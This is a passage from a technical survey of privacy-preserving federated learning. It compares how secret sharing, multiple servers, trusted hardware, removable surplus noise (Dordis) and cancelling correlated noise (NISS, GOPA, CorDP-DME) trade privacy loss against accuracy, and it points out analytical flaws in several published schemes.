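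The experiments do show how much several local steps per round improve accuracy if the noise can be kept small. Heikkilä compared one step per round with a full pass over the local data, which took about 11 to 20 steps. The full pass raised accuracy by roughly 16 percentage points for a small network that classified pictures of clothing, with ten clients and 20 rounds. It raised accuracy by about 4 points for both a linear classifier on photographs and a model that predicted income from census data held by 51 clients. On the photographs, training with single steps needed roughly ten times as many rounds to catch up. The tests used Skellam noise, which takes whole-number values and stays exactly Skellam when independent draws are added. The privacy levels rely on the disputed theorem, so the accuracy gains are better established than the ε values. Real training data are unlikely to behave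 like the 50 records in the example, but a guarantee has to cover such cases too.

### Full local noise under secret sharing

*DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, April 2026; a different team from NbAFL's), short for "distributed differential privacy via secure aggregation", proposes a framework that hides uploads by secret sharing. A client splits each number into several shares. All but the last are random, and the last is chosen so that the shares add up to the number modulo a large prime. The client sends one share to each of several intermediate servers. Each of these adds up the shares it receives from all clients and forwards the total to a main server, which combines the totals into the sum of the uploads. Someone who holds all but one of a client's shares learns nothing about its upload.

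In DDP-SA, each client clips every record's contribution to its gradient, adds up the results, and adds Laplace noise before splitting the gradient. This noise is large enough to protect the upload by itself, so despite its name, DDP-SA is local noise with secure aggregation on top, and its privacy theorem guarantees only what the local noise already provides. A client keeps that protection even if all the intermediate servers collude, whereas adding only a small share of the total noise would leave it exposed. However, the larger noise loses the gain in accuracy that secure aggregation makes possible.

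The tests used 10,000 artificial data points, a linear model with three parameters, and between two and six clients. With ε = 0.1 per round and three intermediate servers, the model explained 96.7 per cent of the variance in the test data, compared with 93.6 per cent for local noise alone. Wei and colleagues count this as an advantage of DDP-SA, but both methods add the same noise to the same gradients, and secret sharing changes the sum only by a rounding error in about the tenth decimal place. The difference of three percentage points must therefore come from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

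Secret sharing slowed training from 8.4 to 10 seconds per round, and from 172 to 203 minutes in total. The paper gives the number of rounds as 2,436 in one place and 1,218 in another, and the times fit the smaller number. Over 1,218 rounds, an ε of 0.1 per round adds up to about 122 by basic composition, or about 28 by the paper's version of advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁴. The per-round ε is therefore a poor guide to the privacy of the finished model.

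### Noise that no single server knows

Several servers can also supply the noise, which avoids the problem of colluding clients. Noise added by a single server doesn't protect clients from that server, because it holds their separate uploads and knows the noise it drew. If several servers hold only shares of the uploads and each adds noise, no single server holds a client's full upload or knows all the noise.

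Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025), in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, built such a system, called Clover, with three servers run by separate organisations. The clients split their clipped updates into shares, which the servers add up without seeing any individual update. Each server then draws discrete Gaussian noise with half the required variance, splits it into shares, and adds it to the hidden sum before the servers reveal the result. The revealed sum has one and a half times the required variance, so a server that subtracts its own noise still faces the full required amount.

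PRECAD is the corresponding design with two servers. Either server can subtract its own noise from the published sum, leaving only the other's, so each must add the full required variance, and the sum has twice the variance required. In general, if any one of s servers may subtract its own noise, each must add 1/(s − 1) of the required variance, for a total of s/(s − 1) times the requirement. The excess is 100 per cent with two servers, 50 per cent with three and 11 per cent with ten.

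The table below compares the arrangements for the hundred clients, with one client as the unit of protection. The last column assumes that the server, or all the servers together, can see the separate uploads.

| Who adds the noise | Noise each adds | Noise in the average | μ to a server while uploads stay hidden | μ if uploads are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, full local noise | 4 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
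| Clients, small shares | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Two servers, as in PRECAD | 4 | 0.057 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| Three servers, as in Clover | 2.8 | 0.049 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| One trusted server | 4 | 0.04 | not applicable | no guarantee |

Colluding clients cannot remove the servers' noise, because they did not draw it. In PRECAD, a client keeps its privacy guarantee even if all the other clients collude with one of the servers. The danger is collusion between servers. Any two of Clover's three servers, or both of PRECAD's, hold enough secret shares to recover every upload, and those uploads contain no noise. If each client had added a small share of the noise, μ would still be 2.5 in that situation, which is poor protection but better than none.

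The servers also have to draw their noise honestly. If one of Clover's servers adds none, a second server can subtract its own share, and the remaining noise has only half the required variance. This raises μ from 0.25 to 0.35. A server that adds far too much noise can ruin the model. Xu and colleagues therefore have the servers check one another. To test one server's noise, a second server adds fresh noise of the same kind to it. The third sees only the total and compares its distribution with a reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

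With 100,000 parameters, the check should detect a server whose noise has a standard deviation more than about 5 per cent too low. Xu and colleagues accept that smaller deviations may pass. They set the test at the usual 5 per cent level, so an honest server fails about one check in twenty. With three servers checked in each round, about one honest round in seven would end in a false alarm. A long training run would therefore need a stricter threshold or a rule allowing servers to draw their noise again.

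Clover's main purpose is to save communication. Each client sends only the largest entries of its update, often less than 1 per cent of all entries. The servers must not learn which entries a client sends, because the positions alone can reveal what kind of data it holds. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was comparable to training with a trusted server that received the full updates. Protection against a cheating server increased the traffic between servers about 2.7 times and their running time up to 3.7 times.

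Hiding updates also exposes the model to attack, because the server cannot see whether a client has clipped its update. A malicious client could send a very large one and dominate the sum. PRECAD's servers jointly check that each hidden update is within the limit and learn only whether it passed. Gu and colleagues add that local noise makes such attacks easier, since honest clients obscure their own contributions while an attacker can leave its noise out. Noise added by the servers obscures the attacker's contribution too.

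### Trusting the hardware instead

A single server can do the same work if its processor has a sealed area that the server's operator cannot read. Clients encrypt their uploads for this area, and the software inside adds them up, adds noise and releases only the result. Because the operator sees neither the uploads nor the noise, the hundred clients need no noise of their own, and the noise in the average is 0.04 per parameter, the same as with a trusted server.

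Xu and colleagues describe a system of this kind by Kato and colleagues, which runs on Intel's SGX technology and also lets clients send only their largest entries. Clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the software inside the sealed area, instead of trusting the operator or relying on several organisations not to collude. Xu and colleagues chose three servers partly to avoid this dependence, and partly because sealed processors are known to be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory use. The uploads contain no noise, so if such an attack exposes them, the operator sees what an ordinary trusted server would have seen.

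## Surplus client noise that the server subtracts

When each client adds only a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides the individual uploads, the sum has enough noise only if every client uploads its share. Some phones lose their connection or run low on battery mid-round and drop out. In the hundred-client example, each client adds noise of standard deviation 0.4 to give the sum a standard deviation of 4. If 40 clients drop out, the sum's noise falls to 0.4 × √60 ≈ 3.1, and the privacy loss for each remaining client rises from μ = 0.25 to 0.32, both to the server and to outsiders. For a client that takes part in a hundred such rounds, μ reaches 3.2 instead of the planned 2.5.

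*Dordis* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2024) proposes that clients add more noise than necessary and that the server subtract the surplus once it knows how many clients stayed. The unit of protection is one client, and the guarantee is meant to hold against a server that cheats and colludes with a few clients.

### The cost of missing shares

To measure the problem, Jiang and colleagues took the availability records of 100 unreliable users from a dataset covering 136,000 mobile devices. They simulated training on two collections of small photographs, with 16 of these users as clients in each round. The planned privacy budget was ε = 6, but the missing noise raised the actual loss to 8.6 after 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and to 7.9 after 300 rounds on CIFAR-100.

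One simple response is to stop training when the budget runs out. Another is to enlarge every client's share of the noise in advance. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a cautious version, in which the noise suffices even if only the minimum number of clients needed for secure aggregation remains. *SoK* gives a general rule for tolerating s dropouts and t colluders among n clients, which is to divide the required variance by n − (t + s) instead of n. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings by a private vote among clients, still handles dropouts this way.

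Like the larger shares that guard against collusion, the extra noise reduces accuracy when it is unnecessary. If the hundred clients allow for 40 dropouts and nobody drops out, the sum carries noise of 5.2, about 29 per cent more than it needs. Jiang and colleagues compared several assumed dropout rates with stopping early.

| Approach | ε, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ε, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
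|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore dropouts | 8.6 | 60.7% | 7.9 | 32.7% |
| Stop when the budget runs out | 6.0 | 41.0% | 6.0 | 26.5% |
| Assume 20% drop out | 7.2 | 60.7% | 6.4 | 30.4% |
| Assume 50% drop out | 5.1 | 60.3% | 4.6 | 27.5% |
| Assume 80% drop out | 2.3 | 56.3% | 2.1 | 5.9% |

Assuming a 50 per cent dropout rate worked well on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-100. To choose a suitable rate, an operator would have to know how often clients drop out and how sensitive the task is to noise, and usually knows neither before training.

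The server could also add the missing noise, but the clients would have to trust it, because noise from a single server protects them only from outsiders. With 40 of the 100 clients gone, the added noise would return μ to 0.25 against outsiders but leave it at 0.32 against the server. A dishonest server could also skip adding the noise. With subtraction, a server that fails to remove the surplus leaves too much noise in the model, which harms accuracy but not privacy.

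### Noise in removable components

Suppose U clients start a round, the system tolerates up to T dropouts, and the sum should carry noise of variance σ². To be safe in the worst case, each client must add noise of variance σ²/(U − T). In Dordis, the client builds this noise from T + 1 independent draws. The base component has variance σ²/U, which is the right share if nobody drops out. The surplus components, numbered k = 1 to T, have variance

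σ² / ((U − k + 1)(U − k)) = σ²/(U − k) − σ²/(U − k + 1).

As the right-hand side shows, the variance of the kth surplus component is the extra variance that each remaining client must supply when the number of dropouts rises from k − 1 to k. The variances of the base and the first D surplus components therefore add up to σ²/(U − D), the share that each remaining client must supply after D dropouts. The server can remove the later components.

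Before the subtraction, the U − D uploads carry a total variance of

σ² · (U − D)/(U − T).

The server removes

σ² · (T − D)/(U − T),

and σ² remains. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that this holds for any number of dropouts up to T.

With 16 clients, a tolerance of five and two actual dropouts, each client's noise breaks down as follows.

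| Component | Variance, as a fraction of the target | After two dropouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1/16 | kept |
| 1 | 1/240 | kept |
| 2 | 1/210 | kept |
| 3 | 1/182 | removed |
| 4 | 1/156 | removed |
| 5 | 1/132 | removed |

Each client's six noise components add up to 1/11 of the target variance, so the 14 uploads together contain 14/11 of it. The server subtracts components 3 to 5 of every remaining client, which removes 3/11 of the target variance in total. The three components left in each upload add up to 1/14 of the target variance, so the 14 uploads together contain exactly the target.

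The method requires noise whose independent draws sum to noise from the same family of distributions, such as Gaussian noise or the Skellam noise that Dordis uses.

### Regenerating the exact numbers

The server has to subtract the same random numbers that the clients added. If it subtracted a new, independent draw of equal variance, the noise would grow, because the variance of the new draw would add to that of the old one. But a noise component contains one number for every parameter of the model, so sending it in full would take about as long as sending another update.

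Clients avoid this by producing their noise with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence of numbers. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the sequence. A round then runs like this:

1. Each client picks a seed for every component. It splits the seeds of the surplus components into secret shares and distributes these among the other clients. The seed of the base component never leaves the client.
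2. The client adds all its components to its update, masks the result and uploads it.
3. The server announces which clients delivered an upload.
4. The remaining clients help the server remove the masks, and they send the seeds of their components numbered above D.
5. If a client uploaded its update but disappeared before sending its seeds, the server asks the others for their shares and rebuilds the seeds from them.
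6. The server regenerates the surplus noise and subtracts it from the sum.

Subtracting the surplus noise increases the clients' privacy loss. It is not post-processing, because the server needs new information from the clients to do it. Suppose the hundred clients allow for 40 dropouts and only ten occur. The sum first carries noise of about 4.9, which would limit the privacy loss to the server to μ = 0.20. Once the clients release the seeds, the surplus no longer hides anything from the server, and μ rises to the planned 0.25. The privacy loss to the server is then the same as to an outsider who sees only the cleaned sum. In exchange for accuracy, the clients give up only the protection beyond what they were promised.

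Jiang and colleagues compare this with an earlier scheme by Baek and colleagues, in which each remaining client draws new noise of the right size and sends the server the difference between the new noise and the old. The client has to send the whole difference rather than seeds, because a server with the seeds for both draws could remove all the noise. The difference takes up about 12 megabytes for a model with 5 million parameters and 1,192 megabytes for one with 500 million. Dordis adds 0.6 megabytes of traffic per client with 100 clients, whatever the size of the model. This grows roughly with the square of the number of clients in the round, reaching 5.5 megabytes with 300.

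### Stopping the server from removing more

A dishonest server could ask for too many seeds by understating the number of dropouts. If five of the 16 clients drop out and the server reports none, the remaining 11 would release all their surplus components, and the sum would carry only 11/16 of the target variance. In general, if the system tolerates T dropouts among U clients, the server could reduce the noise variance to 1 − T/U of the target, or 40 per cent if T is 60 per cent of U.

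Clients guard against this with digital signatures. Each client signs the number of the current round and sends the signature with its upload. When the server announces who dropped out, it must show a valid signature from every client it lists as present. The other clients check the signatures and stop if any is missing or invalid. The server can't forge the signature of a client that dropped out, and it can't reuse one from an earlier round because the round number would be wrong.

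Jiang and colleagues also build the scheme into a standard secure aggregation protocol, where the masks provide a second barrier. Clients agree on their masks in pairs, so when a client disappears, the sum contains masks that no longer cancel. The server needs the remaining clients' help to remove these masks, and they help only for clients listed as dropouts. If the server lists a missing client as present to obtain more seeds, it cannot remove the leftover masks, and the sum is unreadable.

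The server might instead receive a client's upload and then falsely declare that client missing, so that it can remove the masks and read the update. *SoK* describes the usual defence, in which each client adds a second mask and the other clients help the server reconstruct only one of that client's two masks.

Colluding clients can still tell the server what noise they added. To allow for up to T_C of them, every client multiplies the variance of its components by t/(t − T_C), where t is the minimum number of clients that the secure aggregation protocol requires. With t = 60 and one colluder, this increases the variance by less than 2 per cent. If nobody colludes, the sum carries slightly more noise than the target minimum. Jiang and colleagues argue that large-scale collusion is unlikely because an attacker would have to control a sizeable share of millions of devices. This argument fits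 phones better than a consortium of 16 hospitals, where two colluders make up an eighth of the clients.

### More dropouts than planned

If more than T clients drop out, the remaining clients have no surplus to release, and their full noise gives the sum only (U − D)/(U − T) of the target variance. With 16 clients and a tolerance of five, seven dropouts leave 9/11 of the target, which raises μ by about 11 per cent for that round.

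The server sees this sum only if the number of remaining clients is at least the threshold t. Otherwise, the protocol stops and the server cannot unmask anything, so the round is wasted but no one's privacy suffers. However, the published protocol does not tie t to T. With 16 clients, it permits a threshold of nine, and if only nine clients remained, it would continue and release the sum with too little noise.

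An operator can close this gap by setting t to at least U − T, which is 11 in the example, so that any round with more than T dropouts stops. The security theorem in both versions of the paper needs the same condition but doesn't state it. Its proof assumes that clients have a surplus component for every dropout the protocol allows, but they have only T.

A generous tolerance does not reduce accuracy, because the server removes the surplus noise. But it increases time and traffic, because each client has to generate more noise components and share more seeds.

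### Privacy, accuracy and running time in the tests

Jiang and colleagues tested Dordis on three tasks with a budget of ε = 6, letting between 0 and 40 per cent of clients drop out at random in each round. In the first, 1,000 clients, 100 per round, trained a model to recognise handwritten characters. In the second, 100 clients, 16 per round, trained a model to classify CIFAR-10 images. In the third, 200 clients trained a language model to predict the next word in Reddit posts. That model is scored by perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is, so lower is better.

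| Task | Dropout rate | ε, ordinary shares | ε, Dordis | Score, ordinary shares | Score, Dordis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0 | 6 | 6 | 61.3% | 61.4% |
| Characters | 40% | 8.3 | 6 | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 8.2 | 6 | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| Reddit | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2,169 | 2,142 |
| Reddit | 40% | 8.7 | 6 | 2,299 | 2,329 |

Dordis kept to the budget throughout and never lost more than 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. In several cases it did slightly better than ordinary shares despite its extra noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a little noise can prevent a model from fitting its training data too closely, but differences this small could also be due to chance. The Reddit result is weak evidence about useful language models, since a perplexity above 2,000 is very poor.

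The ε values are calculated through privacy accounting rather than measured by attacking the models. Jiang and colleagues' published code calculates them in a few seconds, whereas the full accuracy tests took one to two months on eight graphics processors. The budget also gives weak privacy. The CIFAR-10 tests use δ = 0.01, and Gaussian noise that just meets ε = 6 at that δ has a Gaussian differential privacy parameter of μ ≈ 2, so an observer could guess correctly 84 per cent of the time whether a client took part. At ε = 8.2, this rises to 89 per cent. Dordis prevents that increase, but strong privacy also requires a smaller starting budget.

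Jiang and colleagues measured running time on a cluster of rented machines set up to resemble phones with different speeds and connections. Subtracting the surplus made a round up to 34 per cent longer when no clients dropped out, and up to 12 per cent longer when 30 per cent of clients did, because the server had fewer components to remove. Dordis offsets this delay by splitting the model into chunks, so that the server can process one chunk while clients prepare or send another. For an image network with 11 million parameters and 100 clients per round, a round without dropouts took 48 minutes with ordinary shares and 62 with subtraction. Chunking reduced these times to 28 minutes with ordinary shares and 32 with subtraction.

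Secure aggregation takes up most of a round, with or without the surplus noise. *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience* (2024), which proposes a competing method, rates Dordis's overhead as high and classes it as vulnerable to slow connections between clients, which must exchange keys and seed shares before uploading anything.

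## Client noises of opposite sign that cancel in the sum

In Dordis, secure aggregation hides the uploads, and the server removes surplus noise from their sum. Clients can also arrange their noise in advance so that one client adds what another subtracts. Each upload then looks noisy, but this noise cancels when the server adds the uploads. The privacy this gives depends on how much noise is left in the sum.

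### Negated noise shares in NISS

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a different team from FedFed's, proposed such a scheme in *Gain without Pain*. They called it NISS, for "noise information secretly sharing". Each client k chooses a noise variance σ_k² large enough to protect its upload without other clients' noise. It builds the noise from v independent shares of equal variance σ², so v = σ_k²/σ². A tracking server gives the client a random list of v other clients, and the client sends each of them a different share with the sign reversed. It then uploads its update plus its own noise and the reversed shares it received. Every share enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total noise is zero.

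A client that receives a share knows part of the sender's noise and could tell the server. As a precaution, NISS lets each client distort the shares it receives by multiplying each one by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation τ_k. The paper's Theorem 2 gives the variance of the noise left in the sum:

V = Σ σ_k² τ_k².

At τ = 0 the noise cancels completely, and at τ = 1 the sum is as noisy as without offsetting. For the hundred clients whose noise each has standard deviation 4, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 40τ.

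In tests now of historical interest, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran NISS on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, with 30 of 100 clients taking part in each round. With data spread evenly over the clients, perfect offsetting raised accuracy over ordinary local noise by 12 to 13 per cent on the digits and 15 to 25 per cent on CIFAR-10. Perfect offsetting gives the same model as federated averaging without noise, and the paper uses plain FedAvg to represent it. The gain is therefore all the accuracy lost to ordinary local noise, and it would be a gain at equal privacy only if the uploads were as well protected as they are with that noise.

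### Why an exact sum has no differential privacy

Yang, Zhou and colleagues analyse the security of NISS one upload at a time. At τ = 0 an upload carries its own noise and an equal amount from other clients, so its noise variance is 2σ_k². In the example this is a standard deviation of 5.7, which on its own would give μ ≈ 0.18. If a fraction ρ of the other clients collude with the server, it can subtract the shares they know. Theorem 3 in the paper concludes that the client still meets its privacy target if

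τ_k² ≥ max(2ρ − 1, 0).

Under this rule, no distortion is necessary unless more than half of the other clients collude. According to the analysis, if all of them collude, τ must be 1 and the gain in accuracy disappears.

The server, however, receives all the uploads. At τ = 0 it can add them to get the exact sum of the updates, without help from any client. If it knows 99 of the updates, it can subtract them from the sum to get the hundredth. Differential privacy has to hold even against an observer with that knowledge, and since the noise in the sum is zero, μ is infinite. The same is true for an outsider who sees the aggregate.

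NISS's own distortion could supply the missing noise. In the example, τ = 0.1 would leave noise with a standard deviation of 4 in the sum, as much as a trusted server would add for μ = 0.25. Theorem 3 doesn't require this, because it doesn't cover the sum. The leftover noise would also need a separate privacy proof, since a product of two normal variables is not normal.

Dellenbach, Bellet and Ramon (2018) had already described this problem in *Hiding in the Crowd*. In their protocol, GOPA, neighbours in a network exchange noise that cancels, so everyone learns the exact average. They state that requiring an exact average "automatically rules out Differential Privacy" and use a weaker criterion, which compares an adversary's uncertainty about one person's value before and after the protocol.

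Their criterion explains why exact averages can seem harmless. If an adversary treats a hundred values as independent draws from the same normal distribution, learning their exact average reduces its variance for any one value by only 1 per cent. But if it already knows 99 of the values, it can calculate the last one exactly from the average.

### Adding independent noise that stays in the sum

A later version of GOPA restores differential privacy by having each client add a second kind of noise. In *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2020), each pair of neighbours agrees on a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ_Δ. One client adds it and the other subtracts it, so it hides their separate uploads but cancels in the sum. Each client also adds independent noise with standard deviation σ_η, which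 remains in the sum and protects it.

The idea resembles the masks in secure aggregation, but the pairwise noise is finite, so the server still learns a little from the separate uploads. Suppose that h honest clients all exchange noise with one another and the unit of protection is one client. The server's exact privacy loss is then

μ² = 1/(h·σ_η²) + (1 − 1/h) / (σ_η² + h·σ_Δ²).

The first term is the privacy loss from the sum, which only the independent noise protects. The second is the privacy loss from differences between uploads, which both kinds of noise protect. This second loss approaches zero as the pairwise noise grows. Sabater and colleagues use a simpler, slightly larger bound, 1/(h·σ_η²) + 1/(h·σ_Δ²).

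The exact formula gives the values below for the hundred clients with independent noise of 0.4 each. Colluding clients reveal all the noise they know, so with 50 colluders, h falls to 50.

| Pairwise noise per pair | Noise in each upload | Noise in the sum | μ to the server | μ with 50 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
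| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

As the pairwise noise grows, μ approaches its value under secure aggregation with the same independent noise, which is 0.25 with no colluders and about 0.35 with 50 colluders.

With pairwise noise of 0.4, each upload carries total noise of 4, the same as with local noise, but the privacy loss to the server is 0.35 instead of 0.25. The other uploads contain the same pairwise noise with the opposite sign, so the server can use them to estimate that noise. This is a milder form of the error in NISS's analysis, and it means the noise in one upload can't be judged on its own.

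Not every pair of clients has to exchange noise, but with fewer links the noise must be larger. Sabater and colleagues calculated how much is necessary for 10,000 honest clients with values between 0 and 1, at ε = 0.1. If every pair exchanges noise, σ_Δ has to be 1.7. If each client picks 20 partners at random, it has to be about 35 in their simulations. In a chain, where each client has at most two partners, it has to be 9,655. The links between honest clients must also connect them all. A client whose partners all collude gets no protection from the pairwise noise.

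Clients could also lie about their values or leave out their independent noise. The privacy guarantee counts only honest clients' noise, so lying mainly threatens accuracy. GOPA has clients publish encrypted commitments to their numbers and prove, without revealing them, that their values are in range and their independent noise has the right distribution. In a test that trained a simple classifier on housing data with 10,000 simulated users, GOPA was nearly as accurate as a trusted server at a total ε of 1, while local noise produced no useful model. The calculation assumed that half the users might be dishonest or drop out.

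### How the direction of the noise matters

*Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why opposite signs help. It draws two clients' noises as arrows. The length of each arrow is the noise's standard deviation, and the angle between the arrows represents the correlation ρ. Independent noises are at right angles, and noises that tend to have opposite signs point away from each other.

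A server that knows the second client's update can work out that client's noise and use it to predict part of the first client's noise. Only the remaining part, which is uncorrelated with the second client's noise, protects the first client. For μ = 0.25, this part must have a standard deviation of 4, which requires σ²(1 − ρ²) = 16, where σ is the standard deviation of each client's noise and ρ is the correlation between the two.

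| Correlation between the two noises | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| −0.9 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| −0.99 | 28.4 | 4.01 |

Any correlation between clients' noises, positive or negative, forces each client to add more noise. But if the correlation is negative, more of the noise cancels, so the sum is more accurate at the same privacy loss.

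The server can compute the sum from the uploads, so by post-processing the sum can't reveal more about a client than the uploads do. If the uploads together have μ = 0.25 and one client can change the sum by 1, Gaussian noise in the sum must have a standard deviation of at least 4, however many clients there are and however they arrange their noise. The standard deviation approaches 4, which is what a trusted server would add.

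The direction of the noise also affects which facts stay hidden. The figures below compare local noise of 4 with pairwise noise of 4 plus independent noise of 0.4, again for a server that sees every upload.

| What the server tries to tell apart | μ, local noise | μ, mostly cancelling noise |
|---|---|---|
| One client present or absent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A person known to be either client 3 or client 7 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
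| A person behind four clients, present or absent | 0.5 | 1 |
| A person behind all hundred clients, present or absent | 2.5 | 25 |

Moving a person's data from one client to another leaves the sum unchanged if the data contributes the same amount at both, and the large pairwise noise hides the move well. A person whose data is on several clients gets only as much protection as small noise shares give under secure aggregation, because the pairwise noise cancels when all the uploads shift in the same direction.

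### Missing clients leave noise behind

When a client drops out, the noise its partners share with it no longer cancels, as with the masks in secure aggregation. In GOPA the partners can reveal that noise so that the server can subtract it. This takes another round of messages, and it is dangerous if the missing upload was only late. The late upload is then protected only by the client's independent noise of 0.4, so μ is 2.5.

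Vithana and colleagues avoid the extra messages by leaving the uncancelled noise in place and choosing noise levels that account for dropouts. Their method, CorDP-DME, gives the noise of every pair of clients the same negative correlation, which they prove is the best Gaussian arrangement for an unbiased estimate. In the hundred-client example, each of the following combinations keeps the server's μ at 0.25 or below when nobody colludes.

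| Pairwise noise per pair | Independent noise per client | Noise in the sum, nobody missing | One missing | Ten missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (local noise) | 4 | 40 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 40 | 120 |

Pairwise noise of 4 is nearly ideal if every client responds, but a single dropout makes the sum as noisy as it would be with local noise. Pairwise noise of 0.5 is somewhat less accurate when every client responds but much more accurate when ten are missing. Dropouts don't weaken privacy at either noise level, because the server receives less information. Late uploads don't weaken it either, because the privacy calculation already assumes that the server receives all hundred uploads.

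*Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience* (December 2024) describes LightDP-FL, which uses the same approach. Each pair of clients agrees on a seed once, before training, and uses it to generate fresh pairwise noise in every round. The server leaves any uncancelled noise in the sum. The operator sets limits on the numbers of colluding and late clients, and the scheme then calculates the two noise levels that should give the best average accuracy while still protecting clients in the worst case.

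LightDP-FL's privacy condition is safe on this point but requires more noise than necessary. Its estimate of how much the privacy loss can vary adds the contributions of the different uploads as if their noises were independent, even though the scheme deliberately makes them negatively correlated. The estimated loss therefore eventually rises as the pairwise noise grows, whereas the true loss keeps falling. For the hundred clients without colluders, the condition requires noise of at least 17.8 in the sum for μ = 0.25. Under the exact formula, noise close to 4 is enough, so a corrected condition could make the scheme considerably more accurate.

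In tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, LightDP-FL was more than 15 per cent more accurate than training with local noise. It also did better than secure aggregation with enough extra noise for the worst case. A version with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers, took at least ten times as long to train.

The detailed accuracy figures are less dependable. At ε = 9 with up to 10 late clients, accuracy was 61.9 per cent when the design allowed for 10 colluders and 60.6 per cent when it allowed for 20. With 15 colluders, accuracy should fall between the two, but a separate set of results puts it at 53.4 per cent.

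### Cancelling noise with a disguised model

The scheme in *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, December 2024) also tries to keep the model secret from the clients, since a company may regard it as a valuable asset. Before sending out the model, the server multiplies its parameters by secret random factors and adds further noise to the last layer. The clients train on this disguised model and protect their gradients with pairwise and independent noise, as in GOPA. The server then uses its secret factors to recover the real average gradient.

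Removing the disguise also multiplies each client's noise by the server's factors. Yang, Peng and colleagues therefore choose the distributions so that the product of factor and noise is Gaussian, then apply GOPA's privacy theorems to that product.

The product is Gaussian only to someone who doesn't know the factors, and the server knows them. Under the published formulas, each client draws its noise values uniformly between −√2·σ and √2·σ. Once the server accounts for its own factors, the remaining noise is a sum of uniform values with known limits, and it is weak wherever a factor is small. With many clients, the sum of their independent noise is close to Gaussian for any given factor. If one client's influence is spread evenly over the parameters, averaging over the factors makes the server's μ from the sum about 1.7 times the intended value. With few clients, the sum is further from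 Gaussian, and the theorems describe it less accurately.

The paper's guarantee has two further problems. In the theorem for clients that all exchange noise with one another, the paper writes σ_η and σ_Δ where GOPA has σ_η² and σ_Δ². In its tests with 100 clients, each client picked only five partners at random, but the theorem for random partners requires at least 63 at δ = 10⁻⁵. GOPA's simulations suggest that fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

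With cancelling noise and a nominal ε of 3, the model was 83.2 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, close to the 84.2 per cent reached when the noise went directly into the average and the 84.6 per cent reached without privacy. Clients who tried to tell whether a record was in the training data succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But they saw only the disguised model, so this result is little evidence of how strong the differential privacy is.

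### Opposite-signed noise from the server

The server could also try to add noise in the opposite direction to the clients' noise. To do this deliberately, it has to know at least part of that noise. Suppose that secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the hundred uploads, with noise of 40. The server has seeds that let it regenerate a part with standard deviation 39.8, and the remaining part, with standard deviation 4, is unknown to it. If it subtracts c times the known part, the noise left in the published sum is

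√((1 − c)² · 39.8² + 4²).

| What the server does with the known noise | c | Noise left in the sum | μ to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it a second time | −1 | 79.7 | 0.013 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Subtracts half | 0.5 | 20.3 | 0.049 |
| Subtracts all | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Subtracts it twice | 2 | 40 | 0.025 |

Subtracting the known noise once cuts the model's noise to a tenth and raises the privacy loss to outsiders tenfold. Subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so neither accuracy nor privacy changes. To lower the privacy loss to outsiders, the server has to increase the total noise in the sum. The privacy loss to the server itself is 0.25 in every row, because the server can always subtract the known noise from its own copy.

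If the server doesn't know the clients' noise, it can only draw fresh noise. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so subtracting a fresh draw is statistically the same as adding it. The draw may cancel some of the clients' noise in a particular round, but the variances add, so the total noise grows on average. Like the noise that Talaei and Izadi's server adds, the fresh noise reduces what outsiders learn and makes the model less accurate.

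The server can also denoise the sum with statistical estimators, as Balle and Wang do with noisy releases. This may improve accuracy, but it can't reduce the information the server already has.

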